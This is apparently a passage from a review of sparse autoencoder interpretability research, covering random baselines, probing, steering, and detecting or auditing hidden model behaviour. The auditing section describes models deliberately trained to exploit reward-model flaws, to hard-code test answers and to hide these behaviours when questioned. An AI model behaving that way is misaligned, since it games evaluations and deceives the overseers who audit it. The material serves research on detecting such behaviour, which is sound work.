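| Re-randomised, layer 20 | "Stark" | Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions, Tony Stark |
| Re-randomised, layer 28 | "lat" | "latimes", "superlativeness", the surname Dovlatov |

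These look much like the "coff" feature that fires on both coffee shops and coffins, although that one came from a trained model.

### Why random networks have interpretable features

A random network still processes the same token in a consistent way. Suppose that the input $x$ is a sparse sum of directions, which we can write as $x = Dz + e$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions, $z$ holds their few non-zero weights and $e$ is a little noise. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

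$$Wx = (WD)\,z + We .$$

The directions change from $D$ to $WD$, but the sparse weights $z$ stay the same. An SAE trained on the output can therefore find features that fire on the same inputs as before. Real networks also contain non-linear steps, so the argument is only a guide to what they do.

Heap and colleagues also consider that random networks may create sparse structure themselves. They passed two artificial datasets through a small random network, one made of sparse sums of known directions and the other of Gaussian noise with the same mean and spread. Before the data went through the network, SAEs could describe the sparse data with much sparser activations than the noise. Afterwards the difference was much smaller, and the outputs were fairly sparse for both datasets. Both explanations are therefore plausible, and they leave open which one matters more in language models.

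The labels can still be correct under either explanation. A feature that fires on "small" in a random network is a good detector for that word, and an accurate label for it should score highly. Heap and colleagues accept that an SAE may correctly describe the simple processing in a random network, and they do not claim that SAEs on trained models find nothing more. Their result undermines the inference that an SAE with a high average label score has found something the model learned.

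### Measures that separate trained from random

Heap and colleagues looked for differences that the label scores had missed by measuring the entropy of a feature's activation across the different tokens in its strongest examples. This entropy is low if the feature depends on only a few tokens. In trained models, the average entropy rose from early to late layers, so features became less tied to particular tokens. In random models, it was lower and did not rise.

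Features from the noise model had consistently high entropy but poor labels, so high entropy alone does not show that a feature is meaningful. In random models, the more tokens a feature responded to, the worse its label tended to score. Only the trained model had features that responded to many tokens and still had good labels. That combination is better evidence of learning than either measure alone, though the researchers stress that entropy does not measure abstractness directly.

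Earlier studies had found clearer differences. Bricken and colleagues reported that label scores separated trained from random one-layer models, and Heap and colleagues found a larger gap in their smallest models. In a study of chess networks, SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because text itself is already sparse in a way that matches meaning. Rare words usually express rare concepts, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. If so, a random network is a particularly demanding comparison for SAEs on text.

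Retraining SAEs with different seeds also distinguishes trained networks from random ones. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, with the same settings as for the trained one. The feature labels could still achieve high detection scores, but the share of stable features, those that reappear across seeds, collapsed. SAEs on the trained GPT-2 kept a large set of stable features. Both results held over a wide range of cut-offs for counting two features as a match.

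This is a little surprising, because one might expect single-token features to be easy to find again. The size of the dictionary may explain it. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and these SAEs had 16,384 features, so they could not give every token its own feature, and different runs may have grouped the tokens differently. The SAEs that Heap and colleagues trained on Pythia 6.9B had about 262,000 features. A dictionary that wide might be stable even on a random network, which would make reappearance a weaker test, but neither team checked.

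### Random parts in the dictionary

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and restricted the SAE. They built three baselines:

- In the *frozen decoder*, every feature's direction is random and never changes. Only the encoder, which determines when features fire, can learn.
- In the *frozen encoder*, the encoder's weights are random and never change. Training can adjust only the firing thresholds and the decoder.
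- In the *soft-frozen decoder*, directions start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point. If a training step takes one too far, the researchers project it back.

The paper's abstract reports that the baselines match fully trained SAEs on labels (0.87 compared with 0.90), probing (0.69 and 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 and 0.72). The probing test picks the single feature that best separates texts with a concept from texts without it, and measures how accurately that feature classifies new texts. The editing test transfers feature activations from one word to another. For example, an edit might be meant to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and at preserving the others.

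These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features, 160 of them active per token, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

| | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

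The three scores in the abstract do not all come from the same baseline. The soft-frozen decoder matches the trained SAE on editing and comes close on labels, where it scores 0.88 in the body of the paper. The probing score of 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, which does much worse on editing. No baseline matches the trained SAE on every test. The frozen encoder does worse on all of them, and only about 30% of its features have a label score above 0.7, where guessing would give 0.5.

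Label and probing scores depend only on when a feature fires, which the encoder can still learn when the decoder is frozen. A good label score for a frozen or soft-frozen decoder therefore does not mean that random detectors are interpretable. Only the frozen-encoder baseline makes the detectors random, and most of its labels are poor. The frozen decoder in the table is not completely random either, because Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations. More of them therefore lie near the directions in which activations vary most. With directions drawn uniformly, explained variance falls from 57% to 43% and the probing score from 0.69 to 0.67.

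Even so, a frozen decoder doing this well casts doubt on treating a good probing score as evidence that the directions are right. The researchers point out that a dictionary with tens of thousands of features will by chance contain some that correlate with almost any concept.

### How much a soft-frozen feature can learn

A cosine of 0.8 sounds close to the random start, but it leaves a lot of room to learn. Let $d_0$ be a feature's starting direction and $u$ any direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1. The feature can move to

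$$d = 0.8\,d_0 + 0.6\,u .$$

This direction also has length 1. Its cosine is 0.8 with the random start, as required, and 0.6 with $u$. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's activation space, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given target, so training can increase the cosine with $u$ roughly thirtyfold.

The limit is slightly higher across a whole dictionary. Of 73,728 random starting directions, the one closest to a given target has a cosine of about 0.09 with it, an angle of 85 degrees. The constraint lets that direction move up to 37 degrees, which can bring it within 48 degrees of the target. The cosine is then 0.67, just below the 0.7 that the seed studies count as a match.

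Several features can also work together. If $n$ features have perpendicular starts, each lean towards $u$ as far as they can, and fire equally, the cosine between their sum and $u$ is

$$\frac{0.6\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{0.64+0.36\,n}},$$

which is 0.73 for two features and 0.83 for four. With 160 features active on each token, there is room for such groups.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that the soft-frozen decoder is very unlikely to learn meaningful directions. They calculate that the chance of a given target lying within reach of any feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. The calculation is correct if "within reach" means lining up exactly with the target, but it does not rule out a cosine of 0.6 between a feature and the target, which may be enough for the feature to be useful.

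The team also tried stricter limits, which are a better test of its argument:

| Minimum cosine with the start | Highest possible cosine with a perpendicular direction | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 73% | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 69% | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen, uniform directions) | 0 | 43% | 0.67 | 0.56 |

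With the limit at 0.95, the directions can learn fairly little, but the editing score is still 0.68. This supports the claim that a good editing score does not require well-aligned features. However, the score falls to 0.56 when the directions cannot move at all, so the small amount they learn makes a large difference. The probing score hardly depends on the limit and is slightly higher for fully frozen directions than for any soft-frozen ones.

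### Whether trained SAEs beat the baselines

Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison with three seeds on two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B. Fully trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons with a frozen variant. They were also significantly better in 21 of the 30 comparisons on one-feature probing and 20 on editing. With only three seeds, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that frozen and fully trained SAEs perform equally well. "Match" therefore overstates the overall result, although many of the gaps are small.

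Some of the editing results are close because the trained SAEs barely did better than no edit. An edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5, because it fails to change the intended fact but preserves all the others. On layer 19 of Gemma, the trained SAEs scored 0.51 and the baselines 0.49 to 0.51. Layer 12 is more informative because the trained SAEs scored 0.72 there.

The benchmarks are also noisy. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the SAEBench tests five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed of the test. For one-feature probing, two single runs had to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, but the gap between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder was 0.029. Averaging over three seeds reduces the noise, but the trained SAEs' scores had a standard deviation of 0.026 across seeds. The data are therefore compatible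 with either no difference or a modest advantage for training.

A newer version of the probing test uses 113 datasets instead of 5, and a score difference of only 0.004 is enough to tell two SAEs apart. Chanin found it the most reliable of the tests, so it would be a better way to compare trained SAEs with frozen ones. Two other SAEBench tests fail to rank SAEs with more training above those with less. They delete the features most closely tied to a concept and measure the effect on classifiers. With 500 features deleted, the scores fell as the SAE trained, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better.

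The first version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. The revised version concludes only that current metrics are not enough to show that they do, and Korznikov and colleagues describe it as a critique of evaluation, not a verdict on SAEs. The narrower conclusion fits the evidence better. When a trained dictionary and a partly random one score similarly on a test, the trained dictionary may be poor, or the test may miss what is good about it. The team recommends training all three baselines alongside any new SAE design and reporting the gap on each test separately.

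### Recovering known directions

Researchers can distinguish between these possibilities with artificial data, because they can compare the learned features with the directions that generated the data. In the experiment with 3,200 known directions described earlier, all four designs reconstructed the activations fairly well, but only TopK recovered a substantial share of the directions. Even when every direction was equally common, the other three designs explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK feature.

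These data are simpler than real activations, because each direction is active independently of the others. Korznikov and colleagues therefore also used SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with 16,384 known directions. Many of them form hierarchies, in which a specific direction can be active only when its parent is. The team measured the average cosine between each true direction and its nearest feature:

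| Design | 20 active features | 100 active features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.31 | 0.38 |

TopK again did best, and the other designs again combined poor recovery with high explained variance (77–89%).

On Gemma, frozen versions of TopK came close to the trained version, as they did for other designs. Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK's advantage on artificial data does not carry over to real activations. But this inference relies on the same tests they show to be insufficient. If those tests don't show whether a dictionary contains the right directions, they also don't show whether TopK finds more of them than other designs do.

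Researchers can also use known directions to check the tests. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs on SynthSAEBench and compared their scores on artificial versions of three SAEBench tests with how well they had recovered the true directions. One of the deletion tests measures how well an SAE can remove a misleading association from a classifier. When this test deleted many features, its scores were negatively correlated with recovery of the true directions, so researchers who chose an SAE by that score would tend to pick a worse one. Researchers cannot check label scores this way, because artificial directions have no text to describe.

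## What fragile features mean for detecting and auditing behaviour

A dictionary may have the wrong directions and still help auditors catch a model misbehaving. Auditors could use its features to discover problems nobody thought to look for, to recognise a known behaviour when it occurs, or to certify that a behaviour is absent. A feature that misses many cases can still be useful for discovery, because people can check whatever it finds, but it isn't enough for certification, because auditors have nothing to check when it fails to activate.

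### Concluding that something is absent

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a transcript contains deception, and a deception feature stays silent on it. Let $p$ be the prior probability, $s$ the feature's sensitivity and $f$ its false-firing rate, meaning the share of texts without the concept on which it fires anyway. The probability that the transcript contains deception after all is

$$\frac{p\,(1-s)}{p\,(1-s) + (1-p)(1-f)} .$$

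With a false-firing rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 0.70, this is 0.030 / (0.030 + 0.891), or 3.3%. With a sensitivity of 0.95 it is 0.6%. A similar calculation gives the probability of deception when the feature fires:

| Sensitivity | False-firing rate | Probability if it fires | Probability if it is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1% | 89% | 3.3% |
| 0.95 | 1% | 91% | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 10% | 44% | 3.6% |
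| 0.95 | 10% | 51% | 0.6% |

The conclusion depends mostly on the false-firing rate when the feature fires, and almost entirely on sensitivity when it doesn't. Sensitivity would have to be about 99% to bring the probability that the behaviour is present down to 0.1% when the feature doesn't fire. The miss rates on Serbian text suggest that a sensitivity of 70% is not a pessimistic guess.

Checking more transcripts helps only if the feature's misses are independent. Suppose an auditor has three transcripts from one model, and either all of them contain deception or none do. If the feature has a separate 30% chance of missing deception in each one, and it does not activate on any of them, the probability of deception falls from 10% to 0.3%. But features tend to miss particular kinds of text, such as an unfamiliar script or a case that another feature has absorbed. If the three transcripts are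 of the same kind, and the feature always misses deception in 30% of kinds, the probability falls only to 3.3%, the same as after checking one transcript.

### Features compared with probes

The main alternative to using a feature to recognise a known concept is a probe, which is easy to train if labelled examples are available. A probe should do better than a feature on texts like its training examples. Researchers hoped that features would do better on unfamiliar texts, because a probe can learn any quirk of its training set, while a few interpretable features might capture only the concept.

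Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 on prompts from users who intend harm. Their 4,046 training examples came from one collection of harmful requests and one of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks (text meant to trick a model into complying) to some harmful prompts and put some prompts inside harmless tasks, such as counting the words in a harmful request. The 3,850 unfamiliar test prompts came from other collections, with different jailbreaks and different harmless tasks.

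The team measured performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1. A linear probe on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Single features from the original SAEs did much worse, even on the training set. Probes that used five or more features came close to the linear probe on familiar prompts, but their AUC fell more on unfamiliar ones, contrary to the team's prediction.

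The ordinary probe was almost perfect, so features could at best have tied with it. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) gave features more chances to outperform ordinary probes, using 113 yes-or-no tasks that ranged from recognising basketball players' names to judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and trained a classifier on them. They compared these SAE probes with five methods that work directly on the activations, including logistic regression, the standard way of training a linear probe.

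The researchers also tested whether SAE probes would help someone who already had the other methods. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement with as few as two training examples, or when one class was much rarer than the other. When the researchers randomly flipped up to half of the training labels, an SAE probe did no better on average than logistic regression.

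Eight tasks tested classifiers on unfamiliar data, such as translated prompts, altered names and cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Logistic regression generally did better here too. One task was to recognise sentences containing the phrase "living room". A feature labelled as detecting mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on the English prompts, but only 0.64 on their French translations. It did not fire at all on the French phrase, and across 16 languages it was most active on the English version.

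Probes have trouble with unfamiliar data as well. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question has an answer, using 2,000 questions about short passages. On similar questions, the best features were right about 80% of the time and a probe about 90%. The researchers then tested both on other kinds of question:

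- On another set of questions about passages, a few features matched the probe.
- On equations that may contain an undefined variable, the probe and several features did well at layer 31, but much less well at layer 20.
- On yes-or-no questions, the features did badly.
- On questions about the age of a person who was either a celebrity or invented, some features did fairly well and the probe did badly.

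The probe's accuracy on these datasets also varied a lot with the sample of training questions. Small changes in the wording of the instructions had little effect on either method, so a classifier that passed a rewording test could still fail on a new kind of question.

Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately and always found a feature with an accuracy above 80%, but the search on the original questions had often not picked that feature. Combining up to five features did no better on unfamiliar data than the best single feature. The comparison slightly overstates how well the features would work in practice, because the researchers could see which of several features did best on each new dataset, while a user would have to choose before seeing the results.

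### Why features can transfer worse

Part of the reason is that an SAE discards information. Smith and colleagues trained probes on SAE reconstructions of the activations. These probes had an AUC 0.002 lower than probes on the original activations when the test prompts were similar to the training set, and 0.048 lower when the prompts were of a new kind. The lost information mattered mainly for new kinds of prompt, so a test on familiar ones would not have revealed the problem.

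A detector built from a few chosen features can miss harm on topics absent from its training examples. Suppose that $u$ is a direction for harm and that $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ are directions for three topics, all perpendicular and of length 1. A harmful prompt on topic $j$ has the activation $u+v_j$, and a harmless one has $v_j$. Suppose also that absorption has given the dictionary a separate harm feature for each topic, with direction $(u+v_j)/\sqrt{2}$ and a firing threshold of 0.8. If the training examples cover only topics 1 and 2, the search selects only the features for those topics. A harmful prompt on topic 3 projects onto each of them at about 0.71, so neither fires. A probe trained on the difference between the harmful and harmless averages has direction $u$, so it also detects harm on topic 3.

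| Prompt | Feature for topic 1 | Feature for topic 2 | Probe along $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, topic 1 | 1.41 | silent (0.71) | 1 |
| Harmless, topic 1 | silent (0.71) | silent (0) | 0 |
| Harmful, topic 2 | silent (0.71) | 1.41 | 1 |
| Harmful, topic 3 | silent (0.71) | silent (0.71) | 1 |

Both methods are perfect on the first two topics. On topic 3, the chosen features miss every harmful prompt, while the probe catches them all. The dictionary does contain a feature for harm on topic 3, but nothing in the training examples would lead anyone to choose it. This would fit what Heindrich and colleagues found, and they also suspect splitting is partly responsible. However, nobody has shown that splitting explains the results on harmful prompts.

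Alternatively, the search may pick features for cues that happen to differ between the two classes. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on three tasks where SAE probes transferred badly. They labelled the eight features in each probe and had a language model rank them by relevance to the task. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC on unfamiliar data by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another. These gains were small compared with the drop from familiar to unfamiliar data, so the relevant features themselves probably caused most of the problem, as with "living room".

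Harmful intent may also not be one of the model's own concepts. What counts as harmful depends partly on who writes the labels, and a probe can combine hundreds of directions to match their judgement. An SAE feature might instead track a slightly different notion of harm that the model uses. Smith and colleagues regard this as a possible limitation of the method, since people need to detect harmful intent as they understand it. To test whether features capture the model's own notion, researchers could check whether the features predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it refuses, rather than how people labelled the prompt.

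### Where features did better

A probe learns from wrong labels as well as correct ones. Kantamneni and colleagues found an example in CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature in an SAE with a million features fires on ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where it did not match the labels looked ungrammatical. Three language models classified 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority answer differed from the official label on 25%.

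On sentences with disputed labels, the single feature agreed with the vote more often than a 128-feature probe did, and the probe did considerably better than logistic regression. But all three had about the same accuracy over the full set of sentences, so the feature must have done worse than logistic regression where the labels were right. Finding the errors did not require an SAE, because logistic regression also flagged many of the mislabelled sentences.

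When the evidence is spread over a whole text, most of the apparent advantage of features came from comparing a method that reads every token with one that reads a single token. An Anthropic team reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones if they used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same approach on 60 tasks. SAE probes won 2.2% of the time when they read only the last token and 19.6% of the time when they used the highest activation. When ordinary probes could also read every token, by learning which ones to give more weight, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

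### The text used to train the SAE

A dictionary can also lack the right feature because its training text rarely contained the concept. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) studied this for refusal in an early, small experiment on Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. Other researchers had shown that refusal in chat models depends largely on one direction, the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Kissane and colleagues computed this direction from 64 pairs of instructions, so they knew which direction the SAE should capture.

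Two SAEs had the same settings and 32,768 features each, but one was trained on documents from the Pile and the other on conversations with chatbots, with 400 million tokens for each. A single feature from the chat SAE approximated the refusal direction at least as well as 32 features from the Pile SAE combined. That chat feature fires at the end of harmful requests, just before the model refuses. The closest feature in the Pile SAE fires on harmful words such as "bomb", wherever they appear.

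The usual quality measures barely reflected this. On chat data, the Pile SAE explained 75% of the variance and the chat SAE 81%. The training text mattered more than the model. An SAE trained on chat text with activations from the base model, before its chat training, captured the refusal direction better than one trained on the Pile with activations from the chat model. This is probably because harmful instructions are rare in ordinary documents, so a feature for them would hardly reduce the reconstruction error.

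Kissane and colleagues used one small model and one SAE design, and trained only one SAE on each dataset, so some of the difference could be due to the random seed. Smith and colleagues later found that further training on chat data made single features better at detecting harmful intent in a larger model, but closed only about half the gap between those features and an ordinary probe. If an SAE has no feature for a behaviour, its training text may have contained too few examples of that behaviour.

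### Finding what nobody was looking for

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that results like these are weak evidence about what SAEs do best, which is to list concepts that nobody has specified. A probe can't do this. When people already know the concept, they can train a probe or ask a language model whether a text contains it. The negative results the paper reviews all start from a known concept. In one of them, a benchmark of 500 concepts, four simpler methods detected concepts better than an SAE did.

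Their main example is a method for finding out what makes people click on news headlines. Researchers train an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, select the features that best predict clicks, and have a language model label them. Each label then becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines about protests get more clicks". To test it, researchers can have people or a language model mark every headline about protests, then compare clicks on those headlines with clicks on the rest. This test doesn't use the feature's activations, so it still works if the feature missed some of the protest headlines. According to Peng and colleagues, this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than alternatives such as asking a language model for ideas, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful.

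Checking afterwards catches wrong labels and features that fire on the wrong texts, but it can't recover a concept that the search never proposed. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 headlines are about protests, and 60% of these do well compared with 50% of the rest. With perfect labels, the difference is about six times its standard error. A feature with perfect precision but 27% sensitivity fires on only 270 of the protest headlines, so the difference it shows is about three times its standard error. Someone who tests 5,000 features and corrects for the number of tests would need a difference of about 4.4 standard errors, so they would miss an effect that perfect labels would have revealed. Missed examples matter much less for discovery than for certification, but discovery is still likely to overlook rare concepts with unreliable features.

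Smith and colleagues found SAEs useful for this kind of exploration. In an early version of their experiment, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to detect question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well by using punctuation. The team removed this and other formatting differences before training its probes. That probably helped the ordinary probes in the final comparison, since they would otherwise have learned the same cues.

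Methods simpler than SAEs can also reveal spurious cues in a dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature that separated human from AI-written text with an AUC of 0.82 but fired mainly on punctuation. The AI texts in the dataset more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts more often ended in a space. They then ran a logistic regression classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text, and it too was most active on punctuation. The advantage of an SAE here is partly convenience, because public dictionaries come with labels. An SAE can also separate several cues, while a single classifier combines them into one direction.

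Peng and colleagues do not claim features are useless for known concepts, and they accept that some researchers will consider known concepts more important. Auditing a model for unknown problems would count as discovery, so it is a good test of their argument.

### Auditing models with hidden behaviour

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), ran such a test at Anthropic. They trained a model to do whatever it believed would score highly with reward models, which stand in for human judges during training. They invented 52 flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and taught the model about them through artificial documents. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the flaws and to conceal this when asked about it. The model also began to exploit the other five.

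Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the hidden objective, while the team that could only talk to the model did not. The fastest team used SAE features that were highly active on the training documents that revealed the problem. But Marks and colleagues found that a simpler search by text similarity could have led to the same documents. They also describe other uses of SAEs that did better than this search. The training data described the flaws explicitly, which made the search easier than it would be for a behaviour that no training documents describe.

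In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced human auditors with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so that they could repeat the exercise many times. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a bias towards Russia's interests. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. They then trained every version not to confess, and this training was more effective in half of them. The auditor could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times per tool and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

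The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. The best tools had another language model write many varied prompts, ran them on the target in unusual ways, and showed the auditor the results. One had the target continue raw text instead of answering as an assistant, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. The SAE tool listed the features that fired on 50 general questions, after removing places where the active features had no common theme. It gave little benefit for any type of model.

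The SAE tool did seem to help with one model, which had been trained on documents to be sceptical of AI regulation. The auditor found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 of 16 when it used SAE features about AI governance and criticism of government to guide its questions. A gap this large would arise by chance in under 1% of comparisons, but Sheshadri and colleagues picked this case from 56 models, so one such result would not be very surprising. The auditor did follow up on relevant features, which makes a real effect more plausible. Three other tools did better on the same model, finding the behaviour in 14 or 15 runs.

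A relevant feature doesn't help much if the auditor doesn't know what to do with it. One model wrote code that gave the expected answers to particular tests without solving the problem. The SAE tool returned a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a good clue, but the auditor responded with general questions about puzzles and coding and did not find the behaviour. A more capable auditor might have found it, and a tool that returned less irrelevant information might also have helped. The tool used public SAEs for the original Llama, which may have lacked features for behaviours that the model learned later.

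Both exercises used behaviours that researchers had deliberately added, which probably made them easier to find than ones that develop gradually during training. Even so, failing to find anything was weak evidence that a model had no hidden behaviour. If 10% of models have one and an auditor never raises a false alarm, a clean result from a method that finds 58% of hidden behaviours lowers the probability that a model has one from 10% to 4.5%. On the models hardest to audit, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and a clean result at that rate lowers the probability only to 8.0%.

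### How to check a feature before relying on it

Someone who wants to use a feature as a detector can test it for most of the failures described so far. The following procedure combines the tests that have been most informative:

1. **Define the concept and collect examples without using the feature.** The examples should include different topics and sources, along with texts that resemble the concept but lack it. Keep some sources aside for testing, and choose the feature using only the others. If the feature came from a search for the largest difference between two collections, check that they don't also differ in punctuation, length or format.

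2. **Write several versions of each test text.** Reword it, translate it, and change its script if the detector will have to read more than one. Then write a version that expresses the concept without the usual words, and another that uses the words without the concept. Take these cue words from the strongest examples for every detector in the comparison, so that the test is equally hard for all of them. Have speakers of each language check the translations, and check that every version still has the right label.

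3. **Train a probe on the same examples.** Let it read as many tokens as the feature can, and compare the two on the sources kept aside. Asking a language model whether the text contains the concept is another useful baseline. If the probe does better on every version, there is little reason to use the feature for detection, although its strongest examples may still reveal errors in the labels.

4. **Look for the feature in SAEs trained with other seeds.** Many features do not come back, as Paulo and Belrose found. One that doesn't can still be a reliable detector, because its weights no longer change once training is over, but the next version of the SAE may not contain it. If the SAE was trained on text that seldom contains the concept, train one on more suitable text before concluding that the model has no feature for it.

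5. **Fix the threshold, then measure both kinds of error.** Set the threshold on ordinary text, before looking at the test results. Report sensitivity separately for each version of the texts, with the number of examples. A feature with a true sensitivity of 95% has about a 5% chance of firing on all of 59 independent examples, so claiming at least 95% requires 59 examples without a single miss. Claiming 99% requires 299.

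6. **Report precision at the frequency expected in use.** Take a feature with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a false-firing rate of 1%. If half of the texts contain the concept, its precision is 99%. If one text in 1,000 does, its precision is about 9%, so more than ten out of eleven alarms are false. Reporting the false-firing rate lets other people calculate the precision for their own data.

Anyone who treats an inactive feature as evidence that a behaviour is absent should use the feature's sensitivity on the kind of text being checked, not its average sensitivity. Suppose a feature detects 95% of cases in English and 65% in Serbian Cyrillic, for an average of 80%. If the behaviour initially has a 10% probability of being present, finding the feature inactive lowers that to 0.6% for an English transcript but only to 3.8% for a Cyrillic one.

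## Whether changing a feature changes the concept

A feature represents a concept only if changing the feature also changes the concept's role in the output, even if the feature detects the concept perfectly. Researchers test this by *steering*, which means raising or lowering a feature's activation while the model runs and comparing the text it writes with and without the change. Many features have the expected kind of effect, but it is hard to predict from their labels how strong or consistent the effect will be.

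### How steering works

One method adds a multiple of the feature's decoder direction to the activation vector at every token, so that $x$ becomes $x+\alpha d_i$. The other, called *clamping*, fixes the feature's activation at a chosen value. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe the procedure, which they take from Anthropic. They encode $x$, replace $z_i$ with $\alpha$, decode the result, and add back the error that the SAE made on the original vector. Everything else cancels, which leaves

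$$x' = x + (\alpha - z_i)\,d_i .$$

Both methods move the activation along the same line and differ only in how far. If the coffee feature is at 3 and researchers clamp it at 10, they add seven times its direction. Clamping it at zero, known as *ablation*, removes the feature's contribution. Ablation changes nothing where the feature is already at zero, so ablating a coffee feature with a sensitivity of 27% would have no effect on 73% of the texts about coffee.

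Ablating features also can't remove anything that the SAE failed to reconstruct, and *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) treats this as a limit on what any analysis of features can establish. The reconstruction error can be large. If its squared length is a quarter of the activation's, the error vector is half as long as the activation. Information about a concept could remain in that error even after every related feature is removed.

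### What success would show

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that steering can confirm a label in a way that more examples cannot, because the examples may all share a quirk of the dataset they came from.

But a direction can push the output towards a topic without being the one the model uses to represent it. Suppose the model represents coffee along a direction $u$, and a feature has the direction $0.6u+0.8w$, where $w$ is unrelated and perpendicular to $u$. Adding ten times the feature's direction adds 6 units of coffee, which may be enough to change the subject. Now suppose a text about coffee has 5 units of $u$, and the feature fires on it at 1. Ablating the feature removes only 0.6 of the 5 units, or 12%. Strengthening the feature would make it look like the coffee feature, although the model hardly depends on it. A feature near the output might also just make the word "coffee" more likely,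 and play no part in recognising coffee.

Turning a feature up tests whether it is enough to produce the concept, and removing it (ablation) tests whether the model needs it. If ablation has no effect, the result is ambiguous because other features may carry the same information.

### Coffee, caskets and robins

Ronge and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B with features from several layers. These are some of the results:

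| Feature label | Prompt | Without steering | Steering coefficient | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee and related terms | "My favorite drink is" | a margarita | 2 | coffee |
| Tennis and related terms | "My favorite sport is" | baseball | 1 | soccer, then basketball |
| Tennis and related terms | "My favorite sport is" | baseball | 2 | tennis |
| Effects of coffee on health | "My favorite drink is" | a margarita | 5 | coffee |
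| Effects of coffee on health | "My favorite drink is" | a margarita | 6 | hot tea, then coffee |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | "An example for a bird is" | hummingbird | 2, 5 or 10 | American Robin |

The coffee-and-health feature began to damage the model's grammar at a steering coefficient of 8. Other features had no visible effect below 10, so no single strength works for all of them. Steering worked best in the middle layers. It tended to produce chaotic text in early layers and to have little effect in late ones. Three features in layers 6, 19 and 29 share the label "references to coffee" but affected the output differently.

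The layer 29 feature fires on "coff". The team gave the model an unfinished sentence about a funeral at which five people "lowered the", and steered the feature with a coefficient of −20. The model avoided "coffin" but wrote words such as "casket", so steering had evidently suppressed only the word and the model still represented the idea. Likewise, turning down the feature for "exposure to hazards" made the model avoid the word "exposure" in a passage about photography. In both cases the effect matched what the feature fires on and contradicted the label, so steering was a useful check on the labels. Steering also supported some abstract labels. For example, turning up a feature for lists made the model continue "Photosynthesis is characterized by" with a labelled list.

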